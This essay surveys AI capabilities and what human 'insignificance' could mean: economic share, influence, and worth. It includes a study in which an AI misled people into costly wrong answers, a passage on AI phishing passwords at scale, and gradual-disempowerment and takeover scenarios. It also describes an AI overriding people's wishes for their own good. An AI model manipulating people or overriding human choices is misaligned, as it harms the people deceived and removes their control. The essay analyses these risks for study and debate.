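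The evidence that AI has far surpassed people is weaker. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a company founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none reliably beat the market prices they were given.

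Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions as already false or soon to be, which is premature in the case of forecasting. But the bots could be about level with people now because they are passing the human level on their way up. If they are still level after several more seasons, despite better underlying models, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

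Persuasion is harder to judge, because it is unethical to test whether an AI can talk people into seriously harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study in which people gave money to charity but could lose at most a £20 bonus. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, is a somewhat better test. People earned money for correct quiz answers, and an AI model was better than paid human persuaders at steering them, even towards wrong answers that cost them money. The people it misled acted against their own interests, but they didn't know it and the stakes were small.

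Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long. But a machine no more persuasive than a good con artist can talk to many more people than the con artist can. If one attempt in a thousand gets an employee to reveal a password, 10,000 attempts will get about ten passwords.

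### Proofs before laundry

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for clinical trials or physical measurements. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The change of sign matters greatly for large grids. A computer can find the determinant of a grid with 100 rows in under a million steps, but with the best known methods for the permanent, the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra row.

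The theorem means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the number of rows. This limit applies to any intelligence, including a superintelligence.

OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. It is less clear how much they relied on human ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may deserve credit for carrying out the main idea but not for finding it. Either way, they solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

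The same kind of AI is much worse at housework. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, kept its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

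This could mean that physical skill is a lasting weakness of such systems, or just that it arrives later. Recent progress favours the second explanation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests on real two-armed robots, in which success across 16 tasks rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Robots also beat another hard set of household tasks within months, and its designer admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible".

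A plateau is also weak evidence of a permanent limit. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival on those tasks rose 21-fold.

Mathematics probably came before physical skills because, as Patel notes, AI can practise it thousands of times, while a robot has to wait for each physical attempt to finish. Simulation removes some of that delay, but a simulated shirt may not fold quite like a real one. Physical skills would therefore be slower to learn, but not impossible.

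Today's robots are also slow and expensive. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. If progress continues at the pace since September, the best model in a year will complete about nine in ten, taking about 3 minutes and costing about $12 for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it will complete about a quarter.

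## What it would mean for human intelligence to become insignificant

If robots keep getting cheaper and more capable, machines could eventually do most physical work as well as most thinking. Human intelligence might then seem insignificant, but that could mean four different things:

- People do a tiny share of all the thinking.
- Human work earns a tiny share of all income.
- People have no influence over what happens.
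- People's lives have no worth.

Human intelligence could become insignificant in one sense but not in others. A retired billionaire may earn nothing from work and leave most of the thinking to advisers, but still have great influence. A newborn baby does no work and makes no decisions, but hardly anyone would call its life worthless.

### A small share of the thinking

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the research effort of people and AI systems, measuring AI's effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to match it. Each year, efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of a model of the same ability on the same chips, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends increase AI research effort at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4%.

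Suppose the two become equal, at 100 units each, and keep growing at these rates. A year later, AI contributes 2,500 units and people contribute 104, or about 4% of the total. After two years, AI contributes 62,500 units and people 108, which is less than 0.2%.

Growth could be slower by then. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs can't get larger, AI research doesn't speed itself up, and AI effort grows only fivefold a year. The human share then takes four years, instead of two, to fall below 0.2%. Both calculations assume that 25 times as many AI researchers contribute 25 times as much, which overstates their contribution if the copies tend to have the same ideas.

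In either case, people do slightly more research than before, and their share shrinks only because machines do so much more. That share doesn't measure whose thinking determines what happens, since the owner of a large company may do less than 0.2% of its thinking and still decide what it makes.

Even if people do only a small share of the thinking, their share of the income need not be small. Suppose AI can do everything in a drug project except one safety check that only people can do. Every project then has to wait for those people, so they can charge high hourly rates. They lose this advantage only when machines can do the check too.

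### Why the labour share could fall to zero

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do every kind of valuable work. Its two main premises are that computers can do any job with enough compute, though some jobs may need an enormous amount, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or advancing science. Other work is "supplementary", which may include hospitality, crafts and literature. The economy eventually uses compute for all bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people to do it would limit growth. People may still do some supplementary work if compute is more useful elsewhere.

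Once AI can replace human workers, a worker is worth the compute it would take to replace them. Suppose each unit of compute produces $1 of output, and replacing all human workers would take 100 units. Together the workers earn $100, no matter how much compute there is.

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
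| 99,900 | $100,000 | $100 | 0.1% |

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls toward zero because total income keeps growing and wages don't. The rest goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce at least their old wages. If they were contributing less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive market it would already have happened. So their contribution to the AI economy, and therefore their pay, must be at least as high as their old wages.

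This argument concerns workers as a group, and a specialist whose skills are scarce today could still take a sudden pay cut when machines learn the last part of the job. The argument also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and its members might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though workers who own no land might not benefit.

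The premise that compute can replace any worker is also open to doubt. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a machine's lack of a human touch, since few people would insist on a human therapist if a far better artificial one were always available. But some customers may also care whether a human does the work. If people received all the income and spent a tenth of it on services they wanted only from other people, the labour share would stay at about 10%. That share could still fall towards zero if AI systems came to do most of the spending.

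### Gains from trade and the cost of living

Economists who think that people would still find work usually cite comparative advantage. A person can benefit from trading with a machine that is better at everything, as long as the machine's lead is bigger in some tasks than in others.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or 50 translations, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 translations. In the time each takes to do one translation, the AI could make two designs and the person only a fifth of one. If they trade one design for one translation, the person can translate for an hour and receive 5 designs instead of making 1. The AI gets 5 translations for 5 designs, when doing them itself would have taken as long as making 10 designs.

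Salib and Goldstein rely on this reasoning when they expect human labour to keep some value. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect it to Restrepo's model and the comparison between people and ants. The reasoning is a good answer to the claim that nobody would have a reason to hire a person.

However, comparative advantage guarantees only that trading is better than not trading. Suppose hardware is plentiful, energy is scarce, and the AI runs on 10 kilowatts and translates 50 documents an hour, so each translation takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours. A person who translates 40 documents in a day saves the AI 8 kilowatt-hours, so the day's work is worth no more than that. If growing the person's food and heating their home takes 30 kilowatt-hours a day, the wage covers at most about a quarter of what they need to live.

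The same problem can arise with land if a data centre or solar farm can outbid a farmer for a field. In an industrial explosion, machines could make energy cheap by building more power stations, but they could also build more machines that use it. Whether people could live on their wages would depend on which grew faster, the supply of energy or the machines' demand for it.

### What the US figures show

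The labour share in the United States was already at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Commerce Department's measure, the share of gross domestic income that goes to workers' pay and benefits, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half.

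Most of the decline in labor's share of U.S. national income happened before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a fall from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but the share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. According to *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026), economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record income.

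If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour of human work should be rising unusually fast. It rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as its average yearly growth since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth since late 2019 has also averaged 2.1%, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but the economist Gregory Daco says the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

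In November, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), but he also saw signs that it was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. The national figures are too broad to rule out such effects. But they are also close to what we would expect if AI had hardly affected the labour share yet, so they are weak evidence for or against Restrepo's long-run prediction.

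### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose influence because an AI seized their resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could also lose it without any AI seeking power. In its account, people influence the economy, governments and culture both through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and because others need them. Even a dictator needs some cooperation, and a government that depends on educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant rights.

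AI could weaken this influence through a series of ordinary decisions, even if nobody involved wants people to lose control. One company might have people approve every large purchase, which takes a day, while its rival lets an AI system decide in a minute. If the AI's decisions are about as good, the first company has to copy its rival or lose customers. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes it harder for people to take the work back later. As wages fall, companies have less reason to make what workers want. Governments that collect most of their taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying.

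Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, that limit would disappear. An early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it interesting, so it is better evidence that a persona can pass between models than that culture can escape human influence.

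In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people live comfortably while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the severe version, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as in the translation example. Kulveit and colleagues think the severe version could end in human extinction.

The argument assumes too quickly that people who are no longer needed will be ignored. Retired people have plenty of influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. A defender could reply that the institutions protecting retired people still rely on younger workers and taxpayers, and that nobody has seen how such institutions work when they need hardly any human labour. That is a good reason for concern, but it also means there is little evidence about what would happen.

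Part of the historical case also looks weaker now. Kulveit and colleagues say that the US labour share stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it has fallen from 66% to 53%, and Americans have not lost their influence over the government as a result. That decline is much smaller than a fall to zero, however.

### Whether people would resist

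In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such accounts leave out most of the ways societies respond to threats. In these accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička considers this unlikely, partly because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could lead to protests, new laws or major conflict long before machines could do most jobs. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

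There is already some evidence of resistance. According to Reuters, the US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the problem and work together to stop it, but argued that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Both forces are plausible, and neither paper measures which is stronger.

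People have the most bargaining power early on, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who can replace the strikers with software overnight. But early on they have also lost the least, and may see little reason to use that power. Jedlička's point about expectations matters here, because people who fear a loss in advance can act while their work is still needed. They may not act wisely, and Jedlička expects conflict to make the future less predictable, not necessarily safer.

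### Ownership, law and helpful AI

People don't have to think as well as machines to stay in charge of them. They have influence if what happens depends on what they want. An owner who knows nothing about engineering can still tell their company to build hospitals instead of casinos.

Ownership could provide an income. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a 1% share of it would produce ten times as much as the whole economy does today. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Without an arrangement like this, people with no shares and no valuable skills would depend on the generosity of others.

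It is less clear that owners would keep control. If they can't follow the reasoning of the AI systems that run their companies, and lose money whenever they overrule those systems, they will probably stop doing so. They could still choose the companies' broad aims, but that would give them control only if they could tell whether the AI was pursuing those aims. Property rights also need a government that enforces them, and governments have seized property before.

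Laws could reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to go to war, but people would struggle to decide fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's history happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Under such pressure, officials with a legal right to decide might only have time to approve what an AI recommended. A law could instead require machines to wait for people, but a country that waited might fall behind one that didn't, so such laws would work best if rivals agreed to them.

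AI might help, if it reliably did what people wanted. It could explain complicated choices, warn people that they were losing control, and help rival countries negotiate and check agreements. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system faithful to its designers wouldn't be enough, because an AI that faithfully served a company would help that company replace its workers and lobby the government. They are right about that, but the scenario depends on people failing to coordinate, and such AI could be good at helping them coordinate. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could help a lot, but warn that some crucial decisions will come before those advisers exist.

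An AI that cared about humanity as a whole, rather than about its owner's instructions, might keep everyone safe and rich while making every important decision itself. People would still have influence if the AI changed course when their wishes changed, but not if it did what it thought best for them regardless of what they wanted.

None of these safeguards looks dependable alone. Owners need laws, laws depend on governments that care about citizens, and citizens may need AI's help to understand what they are voting on. The safeguards seem most likely to last if people establish them while companies and governments still rely on human work.

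### Worth

People would still have worth even if they lost their share of thinking, their wages and their influence. Suppose astronomers discovered a planet of a trillion people far more intelligent than anyone on Earth. Humanity's share of all thinking would be tiny, but a toothache would hurt as much as before, and curing it would be just as worthwhile.

Someone who concluded that human lives had become worthless would need a further premise, such as that a life has value only if the person living it is among the most intelligent beings. That premise would already make most human lives worthless, since most people are not among the most intelligent. A milder view, that intelligence adds to a life's value, doesn't support the conclusion either. Even if machines were more intelligent, people would be as intelligent as before, and their lives would keep the value that intelligence adds.

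Restrepo points out that work has given people the sense that others would miss them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the model's long run it would barely change. People whose sense of purpose depends on being useful would lose something important. But families and friends miss people for reasons that have little to do with economic output.

AI systems might also matter morally in their own right. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the moral status of digital beings to become a serious question. If a vast number of machines could suffer or flourish, human welfare might be a small share of the total, and someone trying to do the most good might often put the machines first. This would depend on whether machines have welfare, not on how intelligent they are. Human interests would count as much as before, but other interests would outweigh them more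 often.

Moral worth doesn't protect people if those with power over them ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their severe scenario to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems that they neither understand nor influence. The cattle's suffering matters, but they are still kept on the farm.
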